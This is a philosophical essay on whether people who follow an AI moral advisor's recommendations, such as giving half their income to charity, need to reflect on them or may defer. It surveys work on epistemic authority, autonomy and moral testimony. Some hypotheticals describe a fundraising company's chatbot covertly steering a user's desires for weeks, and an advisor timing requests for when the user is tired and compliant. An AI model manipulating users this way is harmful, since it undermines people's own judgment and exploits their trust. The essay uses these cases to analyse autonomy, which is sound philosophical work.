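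The advice is still good evidence of what the user's values imply. It combines their principle with facts they could not have collected themselves, so it can change what they believe. Nobody can consistently be more confident in a principle than in something they know it implies. If the user was 0.6 confident in the principle and only 0.3 confident that they had to give half, they must revise at least one of these once they are sure the principle requires giving half. They can become more confident in the duty, less confident in the principle, or both. Reflective equilibrium leaves that choice to the user, and the advisor cannot settle it by repeating its calculation.

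A list of runners-up has the same limitation. It gives the user more actions to choose from, but the advisor has scored each of them by the values the user entered. If those values are wrong, the user cannot tell from the ranking.

A general chatbot might do better or worse. It doesn't work only from the user's declared values, so its verdict could in principle be evidence of whether those values are right. But the user can't look up how often it answers "required" when something is required, or how often it gives that answer when it isn't.

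### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

The Bayesian calculation treats the advisor's word as one more piece of evidence to combine with what the user already had. Some philosophers, drawing on Joseph Raz's work on law and government, think this is the wrong way to treat an authority. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz argues that people should subject their will to an authority's when following it would make them better at acting on the reasons that apply to them than working things out themselves would. They should not then add its directive to their other reasons, because it should "exclude and take the place of some of them" (quoted in McMyler 2014, *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*).

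Linda Zagzebski extended this to belief in 2012. On her view, if I conscientiously judge that someone is more likely than I am to be right about something, their belief replaces my own reasons for and against it. According to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so software could presumably qualify too.

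Raz argues for replacement using the example of a person deciding whether to sell some shares. Suppose that the person is right 60% of the time, an expert is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the person always follows the expert, they will be right 80% of the time. The two will disagree in 44% of cases, and the expert will be right in nearly three-quarters of those. If the person gives their own judgment some weight by overruling the expert in a quarter of the disagreements, picked at random, their success rate falls to 75%.

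Keren replies in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* that this works for selling shares but not for belief. The investor has only two options, because failing to decide has the same result as deciding not to sell, whereas a believer can always suspend judgment. With the same figures, a person who suspends judgment whenever they disagree with the expert holds a false belief in only 8% of cases instead of 20%, but a true belief in only 48% instead of 80%. Whether that is better depends on how much worse it is to be wrong than to have no opinion. The charity user can therefore stay undecided about what morality requires, but if they are still undecided on payday, the money stays in their account, just as if they had decided not to give.

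Keren nevertheless agrees with Zagzebski that an authority's word can sometimes replace one's own reasons, but he requires more than a better success rate. Suppose that Al knows nothing about a subject and that Sue, a second-year student, is slightly less likely to be wrong. To be justified in believing whatever Sue tells him, Al also needs grounds for thinking that she has good reasons for what she says. An expert can only pass on reasons that already exist, whereas a government can create new ones, as when it requires everyone to drive on the left.

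Keren's condition gives different results for different parts of the charity advice. The advisor has good reasons for its estimate of what the money would achieve, and the user might sensibly let that estimate replace their own hunches. But the advisor's only basis for the claim that people ought to do the most good they can is that the user typed it in, so it has no reasons of its own that could replace the user's.

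The distinction between commands and information matters for action too. McMyler observes that a person can copy a neighbour's gardening methods without being under the neighbour's authority, because the neighbour has not told them to do anything. Jäger (2022) notes in *Epistemic Authority* that people can obey an authority over their actions without trusting it to be right, but cannot believe someone on authority without trusting them. A user who has promised their partner to follow the advisor for a year could therefore give away half their income on its advice while still doubting that they ought to.

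Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that replacement is especially risky when the authority is a machine. Users may assume that such an accurate system has already considered everything they know. It may not hesitate or show doubt as a human expert would. And a doctor who drops their own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis is left with no medical reasons at all. Lange therefore wants users to add the system's output to their own reasons. They should defer by default, but hold back in any of four situations:

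- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider.

Lange suggests that in the last situation the user can weigh that reason against the output, or tell the system the reason and ask for a new assessment. The charity user who supports a parent could do either.

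The two sides partly agree. When none of the four conditions holds, Lange's user defers, much as Zagzebski recommends. Zagzebski also allows people to abandon an authority. Jäger mentions Zagzebski's example of a doctor whose advice used to be sound but who one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The two sides differ mainly in what happens to the user's own reasons while the user defers. A user who continues to consider them is better placed to notice when an exception applies. Jennifer Lackey's *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* rejects both approaches as general policies, arguing that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with the authority's.

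If replacement were right for moral advice, a user who recognised the advisor as an authority would have only one reasonable response, to believe it, rather than the two that the accept-or-reject claim allows. But Raz's argument needs a track record, and nobody can check moral verdicts against agreed answers the way an investor can count an expert's good calls. Success rates that nobody can measure cannot alone support moral deference, though some philosophers defend it on other grounds. Lange thought in 2025 that few AI systems would qualify as authorities even on factual questions, with some medical imaging systems coming close.

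### When the choice really is binary

Some acts do not come in degrees. If the advisor recommends donating a kidney to a stranger, the user may be 0.53 confident that they ought to do it, but they will either donate or not. Savulescu and Maslen's ranked values and Giubilini and Savulescu's ranked options do not change this, although the list of options might include a different act, such as giving blood.

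Deadlines have a similar effect because they remove the responses that take time. Suppose a donor has offered to match every gift that a charity receives before midnight, and the user reads the advisor's recommendation at ten to twelve. They don't have time to consult a friend or reconsider utilitarianism. If they haven't decided by midnight, they miss the matching offer, just as if they had declined it. They can still work out afterwards whether they disagreed with the principle or with the figures, but that can only help with later decisions.

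In other cases the choice is binary only because the designer made it so. An app linked to the user's bank account might ask them to approve or decline a monthly transfer of half their salary to charity. The user could decline and then set up a transfer of a third through the bank, but the app would record a refusal and might lower its next recommendation for the wrong reason. A slider for the amount would let the user give a third without leaving the app. With a box for indicating whether they dispute the principle or the facts, the user could also show the app what to reconsider.

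## What it takes to endorse a recommendation on reflection

Reflective endorsement means approving a judgment, value or motive after examining it. A user who moves an AI advisor's donation slider from half their income to a third has responded to the advisor, but may not have endorsed either figure. The philosophers who developed the concept wrote mostly about free will and autonomy, and they disagree about what the examination must involve. As a result, giving half one's income can count as endorsed on one account and not on another.

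### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Much of the debate goes back to Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), reprinted in Watson's *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do things, such as keeping one's money, from desires about desires, such as wishing one cared more about strangers. He is most interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. He calls a creature without second-order volitions a "wanton". It acts on whichever desire is strongest and does not care which one that is.

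Frankfurt illustrates this with three drug addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates the craving and wants his desire to abstain to win. When he takes the drug, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. The wanton addict has no view about which desire should win. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. In his view, the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, even though he could not have refrained, because he wants to be moved by that desire and so has made it his own.

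If the charity user gives half their income out of concern for the people it will help, and wants this concern to move them, then on Frankfurt's account they have made the motive their own. But if the app sends reminders until the user gives the money to stop feeling guilty, while wishing that guilt did not move them, the user resembles the unwilling addict, even if they understood the advisor's figures well.

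Frankfurt's test requires less thought than the phrase "reflective endorsement" suggests. He allows that people may form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake, so a user could pass in the second it takes to press "accept". A wanton, who has no second-order volitions, can still reason carefully about how to get what it wants. A user might therefore compare every charity on the list and still fail the test, because they don't care which of their desires led them to give.

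In a footnote, Frankfurt mentions someone who admires another person so much that he wants to be moved by whatever desire moves that person, without knowing what it is. Frankfurt calls such cases non-standard and does not pursue them. But a user who wants to follow whatever their advisor recommends is in much the same position, because they have chosen to follow it before knowing what it will ask them to do.

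### Reflection free of manipulation

Gerald Dworkin also thinks that people must identify with what motivates them. In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), he adds that the process of identification must meet a condition he calls procedural independence. His full formula, which Christman quotes in *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, a 1988 survey of the debate, rules out influences that make a person's identification "in some way alien to the individual". Applying this condition means distinguishing influences that subvert people's ability to reflect from those that improve it.

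An advisor that explains its estimates and presents the best case against a large gift would improve the charity user's reflection. One that learned the user is most compliant when tired and so raised the subject only late at night would subvert it. The user might give the same amount and approve of the gift equally in both cases. Frankfurt's test would not distinguish these cases, but Dworkin's would.

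It is harder to classify an advisor that tells a true and moving story about one family the money could help. The story might correct the user's indifference to people they will never meet, or it might stop them asking whether another charity would help more. Even when the condition is clearly met, it may not be enough. Vice (1999) argues in *Personal Autonomy* that a person can satisfy both of Dworkin's conditions without being autonomous.

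### Whether a motive is a reason

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argues that a person who steps back from a desire can ask whether it really gives them a reason to act, and then needs an answer. She writes, "The reflective mind cannot settle for perception and desire" (quoted in the teaching notes *Reflective deliberation*). For her, a desire provides a reason only if the person can endorse acting on it after asking this question.

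Korsgaard proposes a test from Kant, in which a person states the principle they would be acting on and asks whether they could will it as a law. This alone does not settle which laws they must accept, because an egoist can also act on a general principle. Morality requires principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together. Korsgaard connects the choice of law to a person's "practical identity", a description under which they value themselves, such as a parent, a friend or a member of a religion. People are committed to the moral law when they think of themselves as citizens in a community of all rational beings.

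The charity user can test the principle "I will give half because others need the money more than I do" in this way. If their principle is "I will give half because the app told me to," they can further ask why the app's word is a reason. They might answer that the app has better information about charities than they do, but that supports only its estimates, not the principle they entered into it. They may also find that their identities conflict, if they see themselves as both a citizen of the world and the child of an ailing parent.

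*Universality and the Reflective Self*, a commentary on Korsgaard, observes that we cannot choose everything we notice about ourselves when we reflect. Nobody can decide whether to be mortal, for example, but people do have to decide what to believe and what to do. Similarly, the charity user cannot decide how many people their money would help, but they can decide whether to believe the estimate and, if they do, whether to act on it.

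### Learning where a value came from

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, John Christman asks whether a person would feel deeply alienated from a value if they reflected on it in light of how they came to have it. By alienation, he means feeling constrained by the value as if by an outside force, and wanting to reject it and resist its effects. His example is a woman who is devoted to revolutionary activities only because kidnappers once tortured her, which she no longer remembers. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in doubt even before she learns it.

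A person may dislike how they came to hold a value and still pass Christman's test. Someone might think their upbringing was too strict but accept the person it made them. They can also have mixed feelings about the value itself, because Christman does not require wholehearted approval. This avoids a problem he had raised in his survey, that people would have to be perfect in their own eyes if autonomy required them to approve of every desire they acted on. On his account, the charity user could act autonomously while regretting the holidays they will miss.

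These differences can lead to opposite verdicts on the same user. Suppose a fundraising company runs a chatbot that spends weeks steering conversations towards the needs of strangers, without disclosing its purpose. The user comes to want to help as many people as possible and is glad to have this desire. When the chatbot recommends giving away half their income, they do so without asking whether the desire is a good reason for so large a gift. A journalist later exposes the company. The user is annoyed at being tricked, but still glad they started to care.

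Frankfurt would count the gift as the user's own, since they wanted to be moved by the desire behind it. Dworkin probably would not, because hidden steering produced their approval. On Korsgaard's account, the user has skipped the question that matters. Christman would probably accept the gift as autonomous, because the user does not reject the value even after learning where it came from. If learning this had disgusted them, he would say the value had never been fully theirs, even if they had reflected on the gift for a month beforehand.

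### Why one desire should overrule another

In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) objects that Frankfurt had not explained why second-order desires have any special authority, since they are only more desires. Suppose the charity user wants to keep their money, wants to give it away, and wants the second desire to prevail. The third desire does not outrank the other two merely because it is about them. The user might not even care whether it prevails, and would then be a wanton about their second-order desires. A further desire approving of the third would raise the same question about its authority.

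Frankfurt had anticipated this regress. He replied that when someone commits decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no further question. Watson finds this arbitrary because refusing to go any higher does not explain why the desire at the stopping point represents the person's own point of view. He adds that if commitment is what matters, people can commit directly to an action, and higher-order desires are unnecessary.

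He instead distinguishes desires from values. A person's values are the principles and ends that, in a cool and honest moment, they would say define a good and defensible life. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet but see nothing good in doing so. People also usually begin by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires they want to act on, and they often come to value an action they had never wanted before. The charity user, likewise, had no desire to give away half their income until the advisor suggested it, and their question is whether the gift is worth making.

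On Watson's account, some moral feelings are not values. A person raised to believe that divorce is wicked may feel guilty about leaving a marriage they see no reason to continue. Similarly, a user may feel guilty about living comfortably without believing that comfort is wrong. Desires can also distort judgment temporarily. If someone decides to give away half their income just after watching a film about a famine, and finds the idea absurd the next morning, the decision may not have expressed their values. But the later judgment may be distorted too, since by then they have also thought about what they could buy with the money.

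One can also ask why values should have authority. Watson answers that people can reject a value only from the standpoint of other values, and that someone who rejected all of them would have no standpoint left. This answer ends the regress without appealing to ever higher-order desires, but it does not explain how the user came to have one set of values instead of another.

Frankfurt returned to the problem in 1987. According to Christman's survey, he held that an endorsement is decisive if the person makes it without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would require them to change their mind. This makes the stopping point less arbitrary. A diner who has added up the bill twice and got the same total can reasonably stop, and so can a charity user who has checked the estimates, thought about their parent's needs and expects no surprises. But an endorsement can meet this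 condition even if the person is wrong about what further inquiry would show.

*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts this with a different response to the regress, calling Frankfurt's approach structural and Dworkin's and Christman's procedural. Structural accounts focus on how a person's attitudes fit together, while procedural accounts focus on how they came about. Irving Thalberg objected that procedural accounts have their own regress, since an act of identification must itself be autonomous and would therefore require another. Christman avoids this by listing conditions that distort reflection, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that severely limits a person's chances to ask questions. People whose reflection is free of these conditions do not also have to endorse being free of them. Korsgaard's regress instead ends when the person finds a law they can will.

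### When the influence also produces the approval

Manipulation is a more serious problem than the regress, because a person may have stopped asking questions only because someone made them stop. One case in Christman's survey is a woman whose upbringing taught her to see a subservient domestic life as her true calling. She wants that life and approves of wanting it. A hypnotist could also implant a desire along with an instruction to keep approving of it, even after the person learns about the hypnosis. The fundraising company might similarly train its chatbot to cultivate both generosity and pride in being generous.

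Frankfurt accepts the consequence. In another footnote, he supposes that someone deliberately caused the willing addict's addiction. Both that person and the addict may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug, just as two people may each be fully responsible for turning on a light if they flick separate switches at the same moment. So the charity user could not disown the gift by blaming the company, and the company could not excuse itself by pointing out that the user was willing. This view of responsibility is plausible, but it is less satisfying as an answer to whether the gift expressed the user's own judgment.

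Watson's account faces the same problem, as he acknowledges in his introduction to *Free Will*. He asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions its members from birth, might have effective second-order volitions, and he notes that conditioning can shape people's values as well as their desires.

The procedural accounts do better, but they need a way to tell distortion from ordinary influence. The hypnotist's victim would feel no alienation on learning the truth, so Christman has to say that the hypnosis has distorted their reflection. That is easy to accept about hypnosis, but less clear for a religious school that discouraged some questions, or a chatbot that mentions global poverty slightly more often than a neutral one would. The accounts are also hard to apply in practice, because users can rarely find out how a developer's training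 affected a chatbot's answers, or how those answers affected them. There may be a fact about how they would feel if they knew, but no one is in a position to check.

Marilyn Friedman, whose objection also appears in the survey, disputes the usual view that a person's principles are more her own than the desires that conflict with them. She imagines a woman who hates doing the dishes but forces herself to do them because she respects the role she was conditioned to accept. The woman's principles come from the conditioning, and her resistance may be closer to what she really wants. The charity user's reluctance to give away half their income might likewise be more their own than a principle they picked up from an app. But it might also be ordinary selfishness, and its conflict with the principle does not show which it is.

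### Huckleberry Finn

Nomy Arpaly doubts that endorsement is needed at all. Her best-known example comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery and believes he ought to turn Jim in, but when he has the chance, he cannot do it. Ordinary akrasia, or weakness of will, is failing to act on a correct judgment. Arpaly calls Huck's case "inverse akrasia", according to Metapsychology's review of her book *Unprincipled Virtue*, because he does the right thing while believing it is wrong.

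Arpaly (2003) argues in *Unprincipled virtue* that people deserve moral credit when they respond to the features of a situation that make an action right, even if they don't endorse their motives or aren't aware of them. She also denies that people are always more rational when they follow their considered judgment. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009), she argues that following such a judgment can be significantly irrational while defying it would be only trivially so. The post adds that this happens when the judgment is itself irrational.

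A charity user might conclude after long reflection that people owe nothing to strangers abroad, but still give away half their money because they are deeply moved by the advisor's estimate of how many children it would save. They still think the gift is foolish. A second user might reflect for just as long and endorse the same gift because their colleagues will admire it. Arpaly's account gives moral credit to the first user but not the second, which seems right.

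Arpaly's argument defends people who respond well to moral reasons without reflecting on them. An unthinking user of an AI advisor may not be responding to those reasons at all. Someone who donates half their income only because the app said so, for example, might have bought a yacht if it had recommended one. They have neither endorsed the reasons for the gift nor acted on them, so Arpaly's argument gives them less support.

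Some of the replies to Arpaly concern her examples. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel, especially its final part, does not support the lesson she draws. Even if he is right about the novel, a philosopher could invent a boy who fits her description. Mason (2007), in *Rationality and morality*, denies that some of Arpaly's supposedly akratic characters are akratic. The charity user who was moved by the estimate may similarly have changed their mind without noticing, in which case their gift followed their judgment.

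A stronger reply is that Arpaly is discussing credit for an action, whereas the reflection requirement concerns moral agency, which includes judging what is right and answering for one's actions. Huck can deserve praise for protecting Jim even if he would struggle to explain why the next runaway deserves help. It was also easier for Huck to feel sympathy because Jim was beside him. The people who would benefit from half the user's income are far away, and the user may need to think about them before feeling anything.

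That reply does not work against *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care*, which makes a similar claim about autonomy itself. It argues that no procedure of rational reflection can make a person autonomous, and that autonomy depends instead on whether their actions come from their substantive commitments. A user who has cared about poverty all their life could then autonomously give away half their income without reviewing anything. But the woman whose upbringing taught her to be subservient has commitments too, so this approach also needs a way to determine which commitments count.

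Many philosophers explain Huck's praiseworthiness by saying, roughly, that his sympathy is his real self and his conscience is only his upbringing. They hold people responsible for conduct that reveals their true values, whether or not they endorse those values. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* argues against this explanation and concludes that philosophers who judge people by the quality of their will should stop talking about real selves altogether. If that is right, we can show that Huck acted well without deciding which part of him was his real self.

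### Whether reflection is reliable

Hilary Kornblith's *On Reflection* (2012) questions whether reflection is reliable. Philosophers ask people to reflect because unreflective thinking can go wrong, but reflection is thinking by the same mind and can also go wrong. If every belief needed checking before anyone could trust it, the results of the check would need checking too. Reflection can improve on a first reaction only if it is good at finding mistakes, and Kornblith draws on psychological research suggesting that it often isn't. People who examine their own reasons tend to find flattering or merely plausible ones and become more confident as a result. In some experiments, people have defended moral answers they never gave.

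Christman defends a reflective account of autonomy, but he describes similar evidence. People take credit for their successes, blame circumstances for their failures, and find flaws in evidence that makes them look bad. He also discusses the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who loves his cousin Sue while married to someone else. When Jude reflects on his feelings, he tells himself that they are only concern for a relative. His jealousy and his cold sweats at the thought of losing her are better evidence of what he feels.

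One reply to Kornblith is that a check can be useful without being more reliable than what it checks. Suppose an advisor recommends the right option in 80 out of 100 cases, each with two options, and reflection leads the user to reject half of the 20 wrong recommendations and a tenth of the 80 right ones. The user corrects 10 mistakes and introduces 8, so they choose correctly in 82 cases. But if reflection leads them to reject 30% of the recommendations whether right or wrong, they correct 6 mistakes and introduce 24, so they choose correctly in only 62 cases. With an advisor this good, reflection helps only if it makes the user more than four times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one.

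Nobody knows these rates for moral advice. Kornblith's evidence is a reason to doubt that people can tell good advice from bad well enough by introspection alone. But a user who checks the charity's figures or talks to someone who disagrees is also reflecting, and has more to go on than their own impressions.

Christman replies differently. He distinguishes two kinds of authority that people have when they speak for themselves. They might have it because they know their own minds best, or because it is up to them which values to adopt. Mistakes about oneself undermine the first kind much more than the second. His test reflects this, since it depends on how a person would feel about a value rather than on whether they understand their own motives accurately.

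He developed this reply for citizens deciding which political principles they can accept, and in that setting he assumes there is no independent truth about which values they should hold. The reply is less convincing for moral advice, because if there is a correct answer to whether the charity user must give half, they have reason to care whether reflecting brings them closer to it.

Korsgaard's account suggests a third reply. Someone wondering whether to give away half their income cannot avoid the question by learning that reflection is unreliable, because they must then decide how to respond to its unreliability. This is a good answer to anyone who proposes giving up reflection entirely, but it does not settle whether people who accept good advice without ever wondering about it have done anything wrong.

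### Three ways to require reflection

Dworkin (1988), in *Moral autonomy*, warned that philosophers had confused very different notions of moral autonomy, and that these figure in claims ranging "from the trivially true to the profoundly false". The claim that a user must reflect on moral advice needs similar care. It could mean any of the following:

- The user must examine each recommendation before acting on it (case-by-case reflection).
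- The user must approve, on reflection, a general policy of relying on the advisor (standing endorsement).
- The user must be such that they would endorse the advice if they reflected on it, whether or not they ever do (hypothetical endorsement).

Suppose the charity user spent a month comparing advisors, decided to follow one of them on questions about money, and then took two seconds to accept its recommendation to give half. They have not reflected on this case, but they have given standing endorsement. A user who never thought about the advisor or the gift has done neither, but might still pass the hypothetical test if an hour's thought would have left them content with what they did.

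Korsgaard gives the best argument for case-by-case reflection. She imagines a lawyer whose late client left his money to medical research, and who then finds a more recent will, easily suppressed, that leaves everything to a worthless nephew. The lawyer disapproves of injustice in general because it tends to undermine a useful system of law. But she believes that this one secret act would do only good, so her general disapproval no longer seems to give her a reason against it. Korsgaard concludes that people must be able to endorse the particular motives that arise from their dispositions, as well as the dispositions themselves. A user who approves of relying on the advisor because its advice is usually good faces the same problem when a recommendation looks like an exception. Lara, who wants people to consider both their values and the judgments that follow from them, also seems to have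 case-by-case reflection in mind.

But the lawyer's problem arises only because she has noticed something unusual about the case. Under a sensible policy of reliance, the user could stop and think whenever that happens and follow the advisor otherwise. Constant review also has drawbacks. Christman describes a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her relationship. Her partner may be shaken even if she has decided to stay. A donor who reconsiders their donations every payday may find it harder to keep giving, even if they reach the same answer each time.

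Standing endorsement fits well with Dworkin's view of autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, some philosophers follow him in holding that autonomy concerns a person's overall state, while freedom concerns particular acts. If that is right, one unexamined gift need not make a person less autonomous. But the policy of trusting the advisor must cover the case. A user who came to trust the advisor by following its advice about eggs has not yet considered whether to trust it with half their income. The user must also have adopted the policy without being manipulated, and a company that earns money from their reliance has an interest in how they decide.

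Hypothetical endorsement demands the least of users, because they do not have to do anything. Christman defends a version of it, but he does not think the capacity to reflect is enough. On his account, someone who could reflect but never does, and who would reject their own motives if they did, is not autonomous. People must also be able to change the traits they would reject. It is hard to know who meets these conditions, because even users who feel content might recoil if they learned how the advisor had influenced them, and they cannot tell until they look into it.

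The accounts make the following demands on a user who accepts the advice to give half their income.

| Account | Knowledge of the reasons | Freedom from manipulation | Ability to refuse | Fit with other values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Not required | Not required | Not required for acting of one's own free will | The user wants to be moved by this desire |
| Dworkin | Must reflect on own motives | Required | Not a separate condition | The user identifies with the motive |
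| Watson | Must judge the gift worth making | Not required, which he sees as a problem | Must be able to act on own values | Required |
| Korsgaard | Must see the motive as a reason | Not a separate condition | Must be able to step back from the impulse | Fits a law the user can will |
| Christman | Not required | Reflection must be undistorted | Must be able to change what they would reject | No deep alienation, though some conflict is allowed |
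| Arpaly | Must respond to the reasons, but need not be aware of doing so | Not a separate condition | Not a separate condition | Not required |

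## The case that each recommendation must be thought through

Several philosophers think a user who relies on standing endorsement without examining each recommendation is missing something, but they disagree about what. Most developed their arguments by asking what is wrong with taking another person's word on a moral question, which they call moral deference or trusting moral testimony.

### An app that gives the right answers

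In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines that Google follows Google Maps with Google Morals, an app for moral questions. A user can ask whether the pleasure of eating a steak outweighs the animal's suffering and get the correct answer. Few people mind depending on Google Maps to get around New York, but depending on Google Morals seems worse, even if its users know that it is reliable. Howell wants to explain why.

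Because the app is reliable, he can set aside familiar worries, for example that moral experts are hard to identify or that an advisor may have a reason to lie. He also describes a man with amnesia who discovers that he used to believe abortion was wrong. If the man had forgotten his wife's name, he should take his earlier self's word for it. But it seems odd for him to readopt the moral belief on the same basis, even though nobody is trying to manipulate him.

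Howell defines deference by what sustains a belief, whatever first prompted it. Users who accept a recommendation on the app's word therefore stop deferring once they hold the belief for their own reasons. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, notes that a person who has grasped the reasons can keep the belief even if the advisor retracts the advice. If a developer announced that a software fault had produced the recommendation to give away half one's income, a user of the charity app who had come to see why strangers' needs matter would lose the app's figures but still have grounds for giving, while a user who had only deferred would not.

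People can even learn this way from someone they have no reason to trust. Landes et al. imagine a biologist whose colleague always jokes that she botched the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she realises she did make a mistake.

Howell thinks some kinds of deference are worse than others. Relying on an advisor for facts seems harmless. It is somewhat troubling to ask a priest what follows from one's own values, for example whether to lie to parents who ask if they were good parents. Not knowing which values the priest applied is worse, and taking a basic value on someone's word is worst of all. The charity user relies on the advisor for facts and to work out what follows from a principle they chose, so Howell's objection to them is fairly mild. He would object much more to someone who asks a chatbot whether strangers' needs matter at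 all and adopts its answer. His argument therefore counts more against the general chatbots that people actually use than against the auxiliary advisors that Lara and Deckers criticise.

### Knowing what is right without understanding why

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, accepts that people can learn moral truths by taking someone's word for them. She argues that they usually cannot acquire moral understanding this way. Moral understanding means grasping why something is right or wrong, and she explains it as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why they ought to give away half their income can, in the right circumstances:

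1. follow another person's explanation of why they ought to;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. conclude that they ought to give half when told only the reason, such as how much good the money would do elsewhere;
4. draw the right conclusion about a similar case from a similar reason, such as how much good their spare time would do;
5. give the right reason when told only that they ought to give half;
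6. give the right reason when told the conclusion about a similar case.

These abilities resemble knowing how to swim, which people rarely learn from an explanation alone. They have to practise.

Hills argues that understanding matters because it helps people judge new cases correctly and lets them do the right thing for the right reasons, which philosophers call morally worthy action. She imagines a shopkeeper who gives customers the correct change only because someone told him that this was right. His motives may be good, but he did not choose the action for the reasons that make it right. Similarly, if someone gives away half their income only because the app recommended it, the act is right but lacks moral worth. On her view, a person who regularly decides this way also has a fault of character, because a virtuous person is a "moral compass" who responds to moral reasons directly.

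Howell argues that deference need not spoil a person's reasons. Suppose Sally and Bobby both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, but Sally tells it because lying is wrong. The priest is the source of her belief, but he is not her reason for being honest. Similarly, someone using the charity app could take its word that they ought to give half, and then give because they ought to. Hills could answer that Sally still does not know what makes lying wrong. Howell and Hills disagree about whether "it is the right thing to do" is a good enough reason, or whether a person must act on what makes it right, such as the lives the money will save.

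Julia Markovits, whose objection Hills discusses, defends people who trust a good advisor. If a doctor has good evidence that a medicine will work and tells a patient to take it, the patient has good reason to do so and may act for that reason. A user of the charity advisor could likewise understand why it is trustworthy, care about doing right, and give because of both. Hills replies that this makes it hard to explain what the doctor has that the patient lacks. But the patient can deserve some credit even if the doctor deserves more. The comparison is weak for a different reason. The doctor knows more about medicine, and Hills doesn't object to trusting people about facts. The comparison therefore supports trusting the advisor's estimates better than trusting its view on whether people owe anything to strangers.

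Hills accepts that people should sometimes defer. A temperate person would drink one glass of wine and stop, but someone who cannot stop at one should not try to imitate them. Similarly, some people should practise making moral judgments, while others would do better to find a good advisor and do as they are told. Hills quotes Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising subtle cases of it. Jones thinks he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist.

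The blog post *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) adds that even if deference is less than ideal, people would not necessarily do better by disregarding reliable advice. Someone who ignores the charity app's advice does not gain understanding by doing so, and may also miss the right answer.

A user who defers first and works out the reasons later can meet Hills's standard, but only for actions taken after they understand the reasons. If they give in January because the app said so and grasp the reasons in February, the January gift still lacks moral worth, though a gift in March may have it. The advisor can also help them understand the reasons. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative instead of mainly deferential. A chatbot that answers follow-up questions might provide something like this.

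Thinking a recommendation through does not guarantee understanding, however, because nobody can understand why something is true if it is false. Howell illustrates this with Alastair, an ethicist who can defend his views brilliantly but made a subtle mistake somewhere. If the charity user's utilitarianism is false, a month of reflection will not help them understand why they must give half. Another of Howell's characters, Urkel, knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions and looks up even whether causing needless pain is bad. Urkel can explain everything that follows from the answers, but Alastair still seems better off. Howell concludes that people who defer must be missing something besides understanding.

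### Beliefs cut off from the rest of a person's character

Howell thinks people who defer to a moral app lack virtue, or at least that their deference doesn't express it. A generous person gives reliably, feels good about giving and believes that they should give, and each of these reinforces the others. An app can supply the belief without the rest. A user might become convinced that they ought to give away half their income and still resent every donation, or never make one. Howell compares this to learning from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera without wanting to hear it.

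Deference can also reveal an existing fault. Someone who has to look up whether suffering is bad probably lacks the feelings that would have made this clear. A belief adopted through deference may also have little connection with the person's other beliefs. The charity user may not notice that the reason for giving half also bears on their choice of career, or that it conflicts with something else they believe. They may then praise and blame people inconsistently, and others will find them hard to predict.

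All these faults are in the person's character, and Howell does not think deferring is generally wrong. He thinks people should usually defer if the alternative is doing something seriously wrong. He compares deferring to using a flathead screwdriver when a Phillips would be better but isn't available.

Howell's most sympathetic character is Gary, who wants to do right, distrusts his own judgment and looks up every moral question. Howell admits that Gary has an important virtue, since he is motivated to find the right answers and good at finding them. But this is the only virtue Gary's actions express. When he keeps a promise because the app told him to, he doesn't show that he is honest.

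This criticism fits Gary better than it fits many users of an advisor. A person might consult the charity app because they already care about poor people and want to help them effectively. Their generosity led them to ask, so the answer does not bypass it. They can also have good reasons to think the app compares charities better than they do. Howell could accept this, because he thinks advice based on a person's own values is more likely to suit their feelings.

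Hills doubts that isolation is unique to deference. A person might "just see" that helping the needy is right and not care very much. Someone else might hear it from a friend, find that it fits everything else they believe, and start helping. Trusting a reliable advisor could be a first step towards virtue, as on Vallor's account. Howell can agree, since he thinks children must defer to become moral agents at all. He would add that once a belief has become part of someone's character, they no longer hold it by deference.

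To escape Howell's criticism completely, a user needs the right feelings as well as the reasons. They could explain perfectly why they should give half and still feel nothing for the people the donation helps. Howell admires a character called Ursula, who reliably acts and feels as she should but cannot explain why and leaves the theory to others. He thinks she would be better still if she understood her reasons. But a user who understands the reasons and lacks the feelings might gain more from spending an afternoon with a family the charity has helped than from examining the recommendation.

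### What practical wisdom requires

Practical wisdom, which Aristotle called phronesis, is the ability to judge well what to do in particular situations. Crisp (2014), in *Moral Testimony Pessimism*, argues that relying on moral testimony is inconsistent with exercising this ability. As Fileva explains the argument, a fully virtuous person understands both the right principles and how they apply to the case. A user who takes an advisor's word for either is not using that understanding.

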